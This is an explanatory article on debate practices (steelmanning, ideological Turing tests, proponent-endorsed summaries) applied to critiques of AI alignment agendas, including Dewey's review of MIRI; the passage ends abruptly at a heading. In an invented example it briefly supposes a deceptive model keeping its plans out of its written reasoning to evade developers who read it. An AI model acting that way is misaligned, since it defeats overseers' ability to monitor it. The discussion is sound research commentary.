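# Steelmanning, ideological Turing tests and proponent-endorsed summaries in the critique of AI alignment research agendas

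## How research agendas get misdescribed, and the practices meant to prevent it

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers disagree widely about where the danger lies and what would help, and many organise their work into research agendas, connected sets of claims, methods and goals that a person or group pursues over years. An agenda's proponents, the people who developed or defend it, often tell critics that they have attacked a view nobody holds, or the view of its weakest defender.

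Several practices are meant to prevent misdescription. The oldest comes from a game theorist's 1960 book, while the ones best known among alignment researchers come from blogs of the 2000s and 2010s. In most of them, the critic does some work on the opposing view before attacking it. They differ in what that work is and who judges it.

### Why alignment agendas are easy to get wrong

An alignment agenda rarely has one authoritative text. Much of the field's thinking appears in posts and long comment threads on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, and the rest in papers, talks and interviews. A critic who reads only the main paper can miss a comment from two years later in which its author gave up a central assumption. Reading everything may take weeks and still leave the critic unsure which statements the author stands by.

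Agendas also change as proponents revise them in response to new results, so a description that was accurate three years ago can be wrong today. Several people usually speak for the same agenda. The founder may hold a cautious version, a collaborator a bolder one, and an enthusiast in the comments one that neither of them would defend.

Proponents who complain of misdescription are not always right. If an agenda has no fixed statement, a proponent can reject every summary of it and answer each objection by saying that the view has changed. Critics therefore have as much reason as proponents to want a fixed statement of the agenda.

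### Straw men and weak men

A straw man is a distorted, weaker version of a view that a critic attacks in place of the view itself. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, analysed a form of the fallacy that they considered new. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, summarises their distinction between the two forms. In the familiar "representation form", the critic misstates the strength of a particular argument. In the "selection form", the critic misstates the strength of the opposition as a whole by choosing a relatively weak opponent to answer, and can do this while quoting that opponent exactly.

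Philosophers and bloggers now call the selection form the weak man. In Scott Aikin and John Casey's account in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the critic picks the weakest of the opponent's actual arguments, successfully refutes it, and then draws a larger conclusion about the opponent or the whole case. In their example, people favour local food because it saves fuel, needs less petroleum-based fertiliser and supports local farms. A critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and declares the movement ludicrous. The point about fuel may be sound, but it doesn't address the other two reasons. Aikin and Casey also describe a "hollow man", a silly position that the critic invents and attributes to unnamed people with a phrase such as "some say".

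In Slate Star Codex's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains why proponents of an idea might mind when a critic refutes somebody else's bad argument for it. His example is an atheist who argues against religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, a small group notorious for picketing funerals. The church exists, so this is not a straw man. But readers who see the example often enough start to treat the church as typical of religion, and other believers then have to begin by distancing themselves from it. Alexander also describes what he calls an inoculation effect, in which people who have seen a terrible argument for an idea refuted become more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they meet much better arguments for it. He offers no measurements in the essay, so the effect is best read there as a plausible explanation of why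 people rush to defend allies they privately think are wrong.

Alexander also grants that someone whose windows the Westboro Baptists keep breaking may complain about them, however unrepresentative they are. Aikin and Casey reach a similar view from the theory of argument. A weak argument may have many adherents, and refuting it can improve the discussion that follows. In their account, choosing a weak argument becomes a fallacy when the critic uses it to close the debate too early or to portray the other side as incompetent.

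If a company cites the crudest version of an alignment agenda as its reason for releasing a model, a critic has good reason to attack that version, as long as she names the people who hold it and does not present her criticism as a refutation of the agenda's founder.

Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that a straw man works because its audience does not know the view has been misrepresented, and that the only way to detect one is to know the correct representation. Many readers know a well-known political position well enough to do this, but perhaps a dozen people know an alignment agenda spread across forty posts and their comments, and most of them are its proponents. This is the best argument for involving proponents in describing the agenda.

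### Rapoport's rules and the proponent-endorsed summary

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and game theorist, gave the last part of *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) to the ethics of debate. Three of its chapters are named after his principles: "The Assurance of Understanding", "The Region of Validity" and "The Assumption of Similarity". A debater who follows them states the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction, identifies the conditions under which it would be correct, and looks for what the two sides have in common. Rapoport took the restating exercise from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who thought that people defend themselves against whatever feels threatening and have less need to do so once they feel understood.

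Most people now meet these ideas in the version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In a passage from his book of 2013 that RationalWiki's *Rapoport's Rules* reproduces, Dennett gives the critic four steps:

1. Restate the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List the points of agreement, especially any that are not widely shared.
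3. Mention anything learned from the target.
4. Only then criticise.

The wording is Dennett's own. He wrote it from memory of an old correspondence with Rapoport that he could no longer find.

Dennett's evidence that the rules work is a letter from Robert Kane, a philosopher of free will with whom he profoundly disagreed. Dennett had taken particular care in describing Kane's views and sent him the draft chapter. Kane replied that he liked it a lot, "our differences notwithstanding", and that it was far fairer than critics usually managed. Kane therefore recognised his own view in the description, which is the aim of the first rule, though nothing in the letter suggests that he changed his mind about free will. Dennett admits that others he treated this way were less cordial, and he thinks some targets do not deserve such treatment.

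People have doubted the practice from the start. Rapoport set out his principles again in a 1961 journal article and, in the same issue, commented on another contributor's paper. That contributor replied in *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961) that he agreed with the principles where their assumptions held, but that they were hard to apply even in favourable conditions, as shown by Rapoport's failure to follow them fully when commenting on him. In *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, Muehlhauser (2016) observed that writers almost never follow the first rule and that in many cases it may not be worth the effort. He still valued it because it helps outsiders, whom Rapoport's scheme leaves out. They can save a great deal of time in getting a quick impression of where a debate stands if each side has described the other properly.

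A proponent-endorsed summary is a description of a research agenda that the agenda's proponent has accepted as accurate before the critic begins criticising it. The practice descends from Rapoport's principle of understanding, but its standard is lower than Dennett's because the proponent only has to find the summary accurate, not wish they had written it. In practice, the critic drafts a few paragraphs, the proponent corrects them, and the critic publishes the agreed text with a note that the proponent accepts it. Readers unfamiliar with the agenda can then rule out a straw man without reading the original posts.

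Endorsement gives much less protection against a weak man. If the critic chose a poor exponent, that person will readily endorse an accurate summary of a poor argument. One proponent's endorsement also doesn't commit the others. The practice gives the proponent some power too, because they can respond slowly or insist on wording too vague to criticize.

A distillation, a shorter and clearer restatement of scattered research, partly serves the same purpose. Someone other than the original author usually writes it, and the author may not have approved it.

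### Steelmanning

Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of a view that the critic can build, even if no proponent has ever stated it. The advice is older than the word. In 2008 Steven Kaas, who blogged as Black Belt Bayesian, wrote that someone who wants to be on the right side of a dispute will refute their opponents' arguments, but someone interested in producing truth "will fix your opponents' arguments for them". Luke Muehlhauser's *Better Disagreement* (2011) brought the advice to LessWrong. It added a rung to the top of the essayist Paul Graham's ladder of disagreement, which runs from name-calling to refuting the central point. On the new rung, the critic follows Kaas in improving the opponent's argument, then refutes the improved version. Muehlhauser noted in a footnote that people sometimes call this version a "steel man".

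The dictionary site Word Spy traces the term "steel man" to a joke in a 2003 forum post about a straw man so big and strong that he would soon turn to steel. The verb came later. In December 2012 the blogger Chana Messinger described "steelmanning" as addressing the best form of the other person's argument, even if they had not presented it.

Critics who steelman a position also judge whether they have succeeded, which is an obvious weakness. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post noticed this early, pointing out that to be sure you have built a steel man, you would need your opponent to admit that your version is stronger than theirs. People have since disputed whether critics should steelman at all.

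### The ideological Turing test

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed the ideological Turing test (ITT) on Econlib in 2011 in response to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist and columnist. Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan replied that one could measure this ability. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In Caplan's version, judges try to tell someone who holds a view from an opponent imitating such a person.

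Caplan's design puts him in a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who have doctorates in social science. Liberal readers question all six for an hour and then vote on which one is not a liberal. Krugman then sits among five libertarians and faces libertarian readers. Caplan set no pass mark, but he offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

In an ideological Turing test with six people, judges who cannot tell them apart will pick the impostor one time in six. If 60 people vote, a perfect imitation should draw about 10 votes, and an impostor who draws 45 has failed. Caplan wanted to compare intellectuals with intellectuals and economists with economists, because we learn little when an economist fails to explain a philosopher's views.

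An early attempt showed the importance of blinding. A libertarian contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy wrote out liberal arguments and asked readers to assess them. He reported in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that more of them thought he had failed than succeeded. But they knew who he was and were on their guard, so he concluded that it had not been a true Turing test. One of Caplan's readers raised the opposite concern at the time, that someone can parrot an argument without understanding why anybody holds it.

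The Alignment Forum's page on *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes Caplan's chat-room design and treats passing as a sign of deep understanding. Running the test on an alignment agenda would be awkward. It needs five people who hold the agenda, another group of adherents to judge, and enough anonymity that the judges do not recognise their colleagues' prose. A small agenda may not have that many adherents. Alignment researchers who speak of passing someone's ITT usually mean only that the person agrees they have stated the view well, which is hard to distinguish from an endorsed summary.

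Two further practices go beyond describing a view. A double crux is a conversation in which two people look for a shared crux, a claim where either of them would change their mind about the main question if they changed their mind about that claim. An adversarial collaboration is a study that researchers with opposing views design, run or write up together.

### One invented agenda in four versions

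The following example is an invention, and so is its proponent, a researcher named Lind. Her agenda fits in two sentences:

> People rate a model's answers, and AI assistants help them by pointing out errors they would otherwise miss. As models take on harder work, better assistants let people keep giving ratings worth training on.

A straw man of Lind's view would be: "Lind thinks people can always tell a good answer from a bad one, so a thumbs-up button will make AI safe." This leaves out the assistants and turns a hope that ratings will be useful into a guarantee of safety.

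The critic creates a weak man by quoting an excited supporter on the forum, who wrote, "The assistants run on the same model they are checking, so they know exactly where it goes wrong. Oversight is solved." The quotation is accurate, but Lind has never made either claim.

A critic who wants to steelman the agenda might write, "Each rater gets two assistants from separate training runs, and each assistant earns reward for exposing faults in the other's report. The rater then only has to settle a dispute over one small step." Real researchers have studied such schemes under the name of debate, but Lind has not proposed one.

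To get an endorsed summary, the critic sends Lind a draft. She changes "find the errors" to "point out possible errors", adds the last sentence, and signs the result: "We train a model on people's ratings, and assistants help the raters by pointing out possible errors. We expect this to work where a person can check an answer piece by piece, but we do not know how much important work can be checked this way. We make no claim about a model that hides its errors on purpose."

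Now take four criticisms and set each against each version.

| Criticism | Straw man | Weak man | Steelman | Endorsed summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People working alone miss errors in long programs | Refutes it | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| An assistant that runs on the same model shares its blind spots | Misses | Refutes it | Mostly misses | Exposes a gap: where do Lind's assistants come from? |
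| Assistants that earn reward for winning disputes learn to persuade raters | Misses | Misses | Damages it | Misses |
| Nobody can check a five-year research plan piece by piece | Weakens it | Counts against "solved" | Damages it | Strikes the point Lind left open |

The criticism about people working alone is true, and it has no bearing on Lind, who introduced the assistants for exactly that reason. The one about persuasion is more instructive. Here the critic has done everything that Kaas recommended, built a stronger proposal and found a serious flaw in it, and Lind can shrug, because she never planned to reward assistants for winning. (She may still gain from the exercise, if separate training runs strike her as a good idea.)

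The remark about shared blind spots began as an attack on a careless supporter of Lind's agenda, but it is also a fair question to ask Lind. A critic would be wrong, though, to claim that refuting the supporter's comment also refuted her agenda.

The research-plan objection is strongest against the text Lind signed, because her signature commits her to the condition that the objection is about. But her last sentence excludes models that hide their errors on purpose from the agenda's claims. This describes her view accurately and also leaves less of it open to criticism. A critic whose main fear is such models can accept the summary and still argue that an agenda with this exclusion does not deserve its funding.

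### Measuring gains and costs

The easiest gain to observe from an exchange is a description that the proponent accepts, since the proponent either says so or does not. It is also the easiest to achieve, and Dennett and Kane achieved it while still disagreeing. A specific concession, such as "I no longer claim that this works for research plans", is more valuable. Thanking the critic for a thoughtful critique does not count as a concession. Concessions by the critic count equally, because withdrawing a bad objection also improves the debate.

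Changed beliefs are a better measure still, but they are hard to verify unless both sides wrote down their views beforehand, preferably as probabilities, because people misremember what they used to think. The most important gain is a change in what researchers work on or what funders pay for, though it may take years to appear and usually has other possible causes. All of these measures are also hard to interpret because nobody runs the same dispute both with and without the practice. A good exchange may be due more to the participants' patience than to the method.

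Having a proponent check a summary takes time from both the critic and the proponent. A proponent who corrects three drafts spends afternoons that could have gone to research. Waiting for approval also delays publication. A criticism held for six months may be published after the hiring or funding decision it should have informed, and by then the agenda may have changed again.

Unfinished criticism is the hardest drawback to measure, because it usually leaves no trace unless the would-be critic mentions it. The incentive to give up is easy to see, however. *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a LessWrong essay, explains that its author does not expect people to pass his ITT before they criticise his ideas, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about the flaws.

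## Whether a critic should strengthen a view or restate it as its holders would

In 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, argued that critics should normally try to restate a view as its holders would, and should try to improve it only in special cases. Zack M. Davis gave nearly the opposite advice in a January 2024 essay replying to him. Davis does not expect critics to pass his ideological Turing test before they point out his mistakes. The choice is partly about time, because a critic of an alignment agenda can start repairing an argument as soon as she sees a flaw in it, long before she could restate the whole agenda.

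### Bensinger's case for restating

Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, recommends that people spend most of an argument learning about the subject, trying to pass each other's ITTs, and looking for cruxes. His ITT is looser than Caplan's chat-room test, since it requires people to describe the other person's beliefs and reasoning correctly but not to imitate their jargon.

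His main reason is that what someone believes is a question of fact. If a critic replaces a mistaken belief with a better one, both sides find it harder to notice the mistake, and the critic learns less about why the other person acts as they do. This matters when that person runs a research programme. If a developer chose a training method for a bad reason, a critic who supplies a better one will misjudge what the developer does when the original reason fails.

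Bensinger is harsher about "charity". People use the word for working out what someone really thinks, for improving on it, and for being nice about it, often without saying which they mean. He would keep civility as a separate goal, and would still guard against thinking worse of opponents than the evidence supports. He also notes that "you're being uncharitable" can be used to dismiss any objection that makes a position look absurd. In 2019 he granted that the vagueness was useful because it lets people drop a false view without much embarrassment, by saying they had meant the better one all along. He has since decided that the word isn't worth keeping. Anyone who measures an exchange by its concessions has a further reason to dislike the vagueness, since it lets proponents concede something without leaving a record.

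He quotes two well-known figures who support him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and started LessWrong, sees steelmanning as a precaution for people who have met only a garbled version of an idea. Someone who has heard about quantum mechanics only from a New Age author, for example, might use it to guess what a sensible physicist would mean. He thinks the ITT is the tool for communicating with someone you respect. The one exception he allows is telling the other person that you reject their reason for a conclusion but accept the conclusion for a reason of your own, and asking whether that is enough to move on. They may say no, because their exact reason matters later.

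In alignment, researchers' reasons for holding a view often affect which solutions they favor. Two researchers can agree that a model trained on human ratings will end up misleading people, one because raters make mistakes and the other because the model may form goals of its own. The first will want better raters, and the second will doubt that better raters solve the problem.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of alignment research, complained in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". His testimony is useful because many people have criticised him, but it covers only what the target gets from steelmanning. A critic might still learn a good deal from an argument that Karnofsky doesn't recognise.

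### Davis's case for repairing

In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Davis objects that an ITT measures how well someone can model another person's model of the world, while people who want the truth are usually more interested in the world itself. He says he could not pass an ITT for believers in Islam or extrasensory perception. He considers this a real gap in his knowledge but doesn't plan to fill it, because his time is limited and he already has strong reasons to doubt that the kind of mind both beliefs require exists.

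Davis thinks steelmanning comes naturally to anyone who wants to learn. If a critic raises a faulty objection to one of his ideas, and a corrected version would expose a serious weakness, then rebutting only the faulty version wins him the exchange but leaves him with a bad idea. Programmers steelman without a special word for it when they revise a colleague's suggested change to their code and then accept it. Davis uses this comparison to argue against Yudkowsky, who had written that people who want to think up better arguments should do so without dragging the other person into it. Two programmers each see faults that the other missed, so Davis would rather they improved each other's suggestions openly.

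The comparison with programming makes arguments seem somewhat easier to check than they are. Programmers can run code to see whether a change broke it, but a critic who alters an alignment agenda has no such test and may remove something whose purpose she didn't understand. Davis admits that people who believe they are steelmanning sometimes produce worse arguments than the originals, and he calls the ideological Turing test a crucial remedy in those cases. He would also use it on someone who seems to be arguing to win. But he regards needing it as a sign that a conversation has gone wrong, which is too optimistic about research agendas scattered over years of posts, because even honest and careful readers often misunderstand them.

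In a later review of his own essay, Davis traced the dispute from Kaas's 2008 advice to fix an opponent's arguments to 2017, when Yudkowsky wrote that he and Karnofsky were both on record that steelmanning people is "bad and you should stop doing it". He considers this a complete reversal of the community's wisdom, and he is troubled that the later advice appealed to the authority of two people when the earlier advice had come with a reason.

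The reversal is less complete than Davis suggests. His evidence is one aphorism and one message that Bensinger had copied from a private Facebook thread, which is weak evidence of what a whole community believed. Yudkowsky also gives reasons in the message, saying that a steelman usually turns out weaker than the argument it replaces and that pretending someone has a good argument when they don't is a falsehood. He still leaves people free to look for better arguments for themselves. Someone could follow both Kaas's advice, which was about how to reach the truth, and Yudkowsky's, which was mostly about how to treat an opponent. Still, Davis is right that the tone changed, and a newcomer who read only the later message would learn to see steelmanning as bad manners rather than as a useful habit of thought.

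### Reconstructions and their labels

JP Addison defends steelmanning in *In favor of steelmanning* (2023), a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He imagines that he dislikes dogs, and that a friend who sees he is sad tells him to get one. If he tries to pass the friend's ITT, he will focus on how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to him. If he steelmans the advice by looking for the part that seems strongest to him, he notices the remark that a dog makes the house feel less empty, and realises that he should get a cat. The friend never recommended a cat and may not like the idea.

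A steelman, on this account, is the version of a view that the person building it finds strongest. Addison compares it to fan fiction and asks people who steelman to say that they are offering their own spin. He advises aiming for the ITT during a conversation and steelmanning afterwards, in private notes or with a friend. He admits that he often stops at the steelman because ITTs are harder, and he suspects that he would learn more if he didn't. Chana Messinger, whose definition of steelmanning Bensinger quotes, liked the comparison with fan fiction because it removes the suggestion that the critic can state your views better than you can.

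One reader of Bensinger's post made the best case for steelmanning in published criticism. When one philosophy paper attacks another, most readers care more about whether the conclusion is true than about what the first author had in mind. If the printed argument is bad but a similar one is good, a critic who ignores the good one has told them little about the conclusion. The same reader gave the example of Bob, who wants his family to visit an amusement park and keeps proposing ways to make it work, and Alice, who keeps rejecting them. Alice should think up a few plans herself, because she may find one that works, and if she finds none, she can explain why before Bob has gone through them all.

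A commenter replying in the same thread agreed that anyone asking whether a claim is true should consider the strong arguments on both sides, but warned that people also use "steelmanning" to mean replacing the claim with a more plausible one. People mix up the two in conversation because they seldom state the whole argument and the claim in dispute shifts as they speak. A critic who finds a better argument for "this training method will make models honest" is still discussing the proponent's claim, but one who changes it to "this training method will make models somewhat more honest" is discussing a different claim, however reasonable it may be.

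The most serious objection to Davis came from readers who asked how anyone can strengthen a view they have not understood. Davis conceded that someone who would fail an ITT badly should admit to not understanding the view. But he replied that understanding comes in degrees, and that people can often get something of value from a text they could not have written. One reader pressed further with a hypothetical case in which a researcher holds a position for five reasons. She leaves out one because it seems obvious to her, and two more because they are subtle and the post is already long. Her readers see only the remaining two, imperfectly worded, and understand each a little differently from how she meant it. A critic who strengthens those two may still produce a weaker case than hers, and has no way to find out without attempting an ITT.

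Passing an ITT does not guarantee that a critic can build a good steelman, either. Another of Bensinger's readers described an argument in which he could state the other side's view well but could not find a version of it that made sense to him, and he thought this blocked his understanding. He also recalled arguing about free will for over an hour with a religious acquaintance, who finally put the reader's point into religious terms and turned out to have agreed with most of it from the start. If either of them had tried to steelman the other early on, they might have avoided the long argument.

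### Two cases

Two invented cases show where each practice fails. In both, a researcher named Marsh recommends that developers read a model's written reasoning before letting it act.

In the first case, Marsh recommends reading a model's written reasoning, arguing that it is a complete record of how the model reached its decision. A critic restates this so well that Marsh's colleagues take her summary for his. She then shows that models often leave out considerations that affected their answers, and concludes that reading the reasoning is useless. Her evidence refutes Marsh's argument but doesn't justify her conclusion, because there is a better argument for his recommendation. On tasks too long for a model to complete without notes, it has to write down its intermediate steps, so a harmful plan would probably leave traces in the text even if the text is incomplete. Restating fails here because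 an accurate account of a bad argument tells readers almost nothing about whether the recommendation is sound. A critic who looked for the strongest case would have found the argument about notes and had to answer it.

In the second case, Marsh has a more modest reason for wanting engineers to read the text, which is that it shows them where a model misread its instructions. The critic, who worries about models that deceive their developers, strengthens this proposal into a defence against deception and shows that a deceptive model could keep its plans out of the text. Marsh correctly replies that this is not his view. Steelmanning fails here, as it did with Lind's agenda. Besides wasting effort, it may lead readers who know Marsh only through the critic to believe that he has been refuted, when nobody has examined his claim about misread instructions. If the critic had sent Marsh a summary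 first, Marsh would have corrected it in a sentence.

Marsh has good reason to object to the second failure, but the first is harder to catch because the summary is accurate and leaves him nothing to correct. He may defend his bad argument, or give it up and abandon a good recommendation along with it.

A critic can guard against both by restating the view, getting the restatement confirmed, and then presenting any stronger version separately under her own name. Yudkowsky's exception and Addison's request for labels amount to roughly this. Doing both takes longer than doing either alone, so a critic with one free weekend will have to choose. She should look for the best argument if she wants to know whether the recommendation is right, but she owes Marsh the restatement if she intends to write that he is wrong.

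### Experiments on imitating opponents

Bensinger and Davis argue from experience and example. Psychologists have run versions of the ITT, mostly on political questions. For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people in equal numbers from each side of three British disputes, over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each participant gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with these reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Ten raters from each side saw each reason.

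The researchers used an absolute and a relative standard for passing. An imitation met the absolute standard if a rater who held the view chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative standard if its rating matched the average that holders of the view gave to their own side's reasons, rounded to the nearest point. About 71 per cent of imitations met the relative standard on veganism, 64 to 66 per cent on Brexit and 54 per cent on vaccines. Neither side of any dispute was clearly better at imitating the other.

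The choice of pass mark matters a great deal. By the absolute standard, only 32 per cent of the vegans' imitations passed, against 71 per cent of the non-vegans'. This does not necessarily mean that vegans understood the other side less well, because non-vegans rated even genuine arguments for eating meat only 4.49 on average, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's imitation could therefore meet the relative standard with a neutral rating.

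The same problem affects the study's most encouraging finding, that people who passed thought better of their opponents. On veganism, 70 per cent of those who passed by the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 per cent of those who failed. By the relative standard, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent.

Brand and colleagues also found no sign that people who spent more time reading about a topic, or discussing it with people who disagreed, were more likely to pass. On veganism, they were less likely to pass by the absolute standard. The study is a weak guide to criticism for two reasons. It asked for reasons that an opponent might give, so a common reason did better than a subtle one. And before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers put them all in the first person and cut the sarcasm, which would have given some of the imitators away.

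*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, on the blog Experimental History, reports a study with a harder writing task, which the blog's writer ran in 2019 with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols. They asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because", and assigned the prompts at random, so about half were pretending. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Then 746 other partisans each judged 16 statements as real or fake, for up to four dollars. Readers did no better than chance, even when judging statements presented as coming from their own party.

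Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did. On average, writers predicted their success rate correctly, but their individual predictions did not track their individual results. A statistical model told real statements from fake ones about 70 per cent of the time, so the imitations differed from real statements in ways that readers missed. In May 2024 the researchers also tried GPT-4 as a judge on 48 statements, and it accepted imitations as real more often than the human readers did. They did not ask it to write any statements, so the result does not show how well a language model would state either side's view.

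The writers succeeded partly because the test was easy. A commenter on the study pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph isn't much harder. Turing's test and Caplan's let the judges ask questions, but the study did not. The researchers suggest that longer statements or a live exchange might expose more of the pretenders. They also mention an earlier study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance law of 2010. This may be because pretending to hold a view on a single policy requires more specific knowledge than pretending to belong to a party.

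### Experiments on arguing the other side

In three other experiments, with 2,734 participants in all, Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker tested whether arguing for a view you reject changes your mind. Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) describes two of them. In one, 484 politically active Reddit users prepared for a debate on universal health care, though the debate never took place. Some only listed reasons for the side they opposed. Others first pictured the life and feelings of their supposed opponent, a young man from Ohio with the opposite politics, and listed the reasons he might have. On a 100-point scale, people who only listed reasons moved 1.52 points towards the other side, and those who also imagined the opponent moved 0.39.

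The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,200 people on the topic of universal basic income. People who simply listed reasons shifted by 5.51 points, and those who imagined a political opponent shifted by 1.72. The researchers' explanation is that people who imagine an opponent produce reasons that fit the opponent's values, and then find those reasons foreign. As this explanation predicts, people who imagined someone who shared their politics and disagreed only about basic income shifted more than those who simply listed reasons.

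These results weakly support Davis, since listing reasons for a position is closer to steelmanning and imagining its holder is closer to an ITT. But nobody checked whether participants had represented the opponent accurately, and a shift of one or two points out of a hundred is tiny.

The largest shifts come from an experiment that rewarded convincing imitation. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people, mostly students, defend either their own side of a divisive policy question or the opposite one. Some only wrote their case, while others prepared for 25 minutes, then debated a partner in an anonymous chat. Participants won only if peers judged that they had the better argument and were not pretending.

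People who argued for the side they disagreed with moved towards it, by 0.91 standard deviations after writing and 0.51 after debating. Smaller shifts remained two to six weeks later. Participants also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, but after a few weeks this effect was detectable only among the debaters. The comparison between writing and debating is the weakest part of the study, because the researchers ran all the debates before the writing sessions and had only 52 writers.

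This result is consistent with the health care experiment, because in both, people who produced arguments for the other side moved towards it. Catapano and her colleagues found that picturing an opponent's life reduced the effect, but Gamba and colleagues did not ask participants to do this.

Two findings from the student experiment bear on the dispute between Bensinger and Davis. Participants whom the judges rated as more convincing did not change their minds more than the rest, so we can infer little about someone's openness to a view from how well they state it. More awkwardly for steelmanning, the researchers decided at random who would switch sides, and people drifted towards the opposite view whichever side they started on, so they can't all have been moving towards the truth. Arguing for a position seems to make it more attractive regardless of its merits, and a critic who spends a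 month strengthening an agenda may come to like it for that reason alone.

### From political opinions to research agendas

The pass rates probably do not carry over to alignment agendas. Americans hear about Democrats and Republicans every day, a point the party study makes in explaining its result, but few people hear about an alignment agenda without seeking it out. A critic can imitate a Republican with a few familiar themes, but to restate an agenda she has to know which assumptions it needs, where its proponents expect it to fail and what they have recently changed their minds about. People did badly on Obamacare, which is a closer comparison than the party labels.

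The scoring is also hard to apply to research agendas. Brand and colleagues could average over many vegans, so they could fairly use a typical reason as the target. An agenda with one founder and four collaborators has no typical adherent, and an average of their five opinions might not match what any of them thinks.

The finding about values may be less of a worry in alignment, where people who disagree about methods often share the aim of preventing an AI catastrophe. They resemble the participants who imagined someone with their own politics and one different opinion, and whose own opinions changed the most. The worry would still apply to a critic who thinks the whole concern with catastrophe is misplaced.

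The finding most likely to apply to alignment is that people judge their own imitations poorly. If they cannot tell how well they have imitated a political party they hear about every day, there is little reason to trust their confidence about a technical view they met in a few dozen posts. Alignment researchers do make such predictions. One, who wrote up a model of the alignment problem drawn mainly from Yudkowsky, expected to do well on an ITT about how hard Yudkowsky thinks the problem is, but not about how soon he expects advanced AI. This careful prediction may well be right, but published tests of such claims are hard to find.

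A test can be simple. The critic and the proponent could each write short answers to ten new questions about the agenda, and a third person could put all the answers into the same plain style so that nobody recognises the prose. Three people who know the agenda well would then guess which answer in each pair was the proponent's. They would get about 15 of the 30 guesses right by chance. If they got 25, the critic would know that she had misunderstood something, and she could start rereading on the topics where they had spotted her answers.

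## Critiques of MIRI's agent design research and Christiano's amplification proposal, 2017 and 2018

Two early critics of alignment agendas showed their critiques to the proponents before publishing them. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, reviewed a line of research at MIRI. The following year Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI criticised a proposal by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Dewey had doubted MIRI's research partly because Christiano's approach looked better to him.

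### Dewey's case for MIRI's research

MIRI called the research "highly reliable agent design". An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as learning to design agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. Most of the work was mathematical. Researchers studying logical uncertainty, for example, asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to facts that follow from what it already knows but would take too long to work out, such as a distant digit of pi. Others asked how an agent should decide when someone else can predict its decision, or how it could trust a successor much more powerful than itself. Ideally, the results would combine into a complete description of an AI system that reasons and decides well, even if that system needed an impractical amount of computing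 power.

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, set out the case for this research before his doubts about it. He had found the case hard to write. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours talking to MIRI and drafting detailed versions, but these neither persuaded them nor seemed to capture what MIRI thought. He settled for a simpler argument, in his own and Holden Karnofsky's words:

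1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor design mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers therefore need to understand deeply what they are doing, beginning with that account.

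He then listed his points of agreement, much as Dennett advises. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also considered MIRI's work on decision theory a very significant advance in philosophy.

Dewey estimated that if researchers brought this theory to maturity and did little other alignment work, it would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered the figure to about 10 per cent after allowing for other research, especially Christiano's. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to find or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also thought that a very promising approach would have won more support among AI researchers.

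His evidence on the last point came from a review the year before. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it asked outside researchers to read five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. This protected well against attacking a weak man, since MIRI chose the material. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers took part, and their opinions were mostly unfavourable.

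Dewey did not think the reviewers had simply misunderstood, because as far as he could tell they had described the papers' questions, conclusions and relevance to AI risk accurately. Accurate restatement is reasonable evidence of understanding, but Dewey judged the accuracy himself, and he had just spent 100 hours trying and failing to work out MIRI's reasons. MIRI's judgment of the reviewers' descriptions would have been stronger evidence.

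He still wanted the research to continue, because he thought a 10 per cent chance of it being very useful was worth some money, particularly as few others would fund it. He thought MIRI's size at the time was about right and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### What MIRI answered

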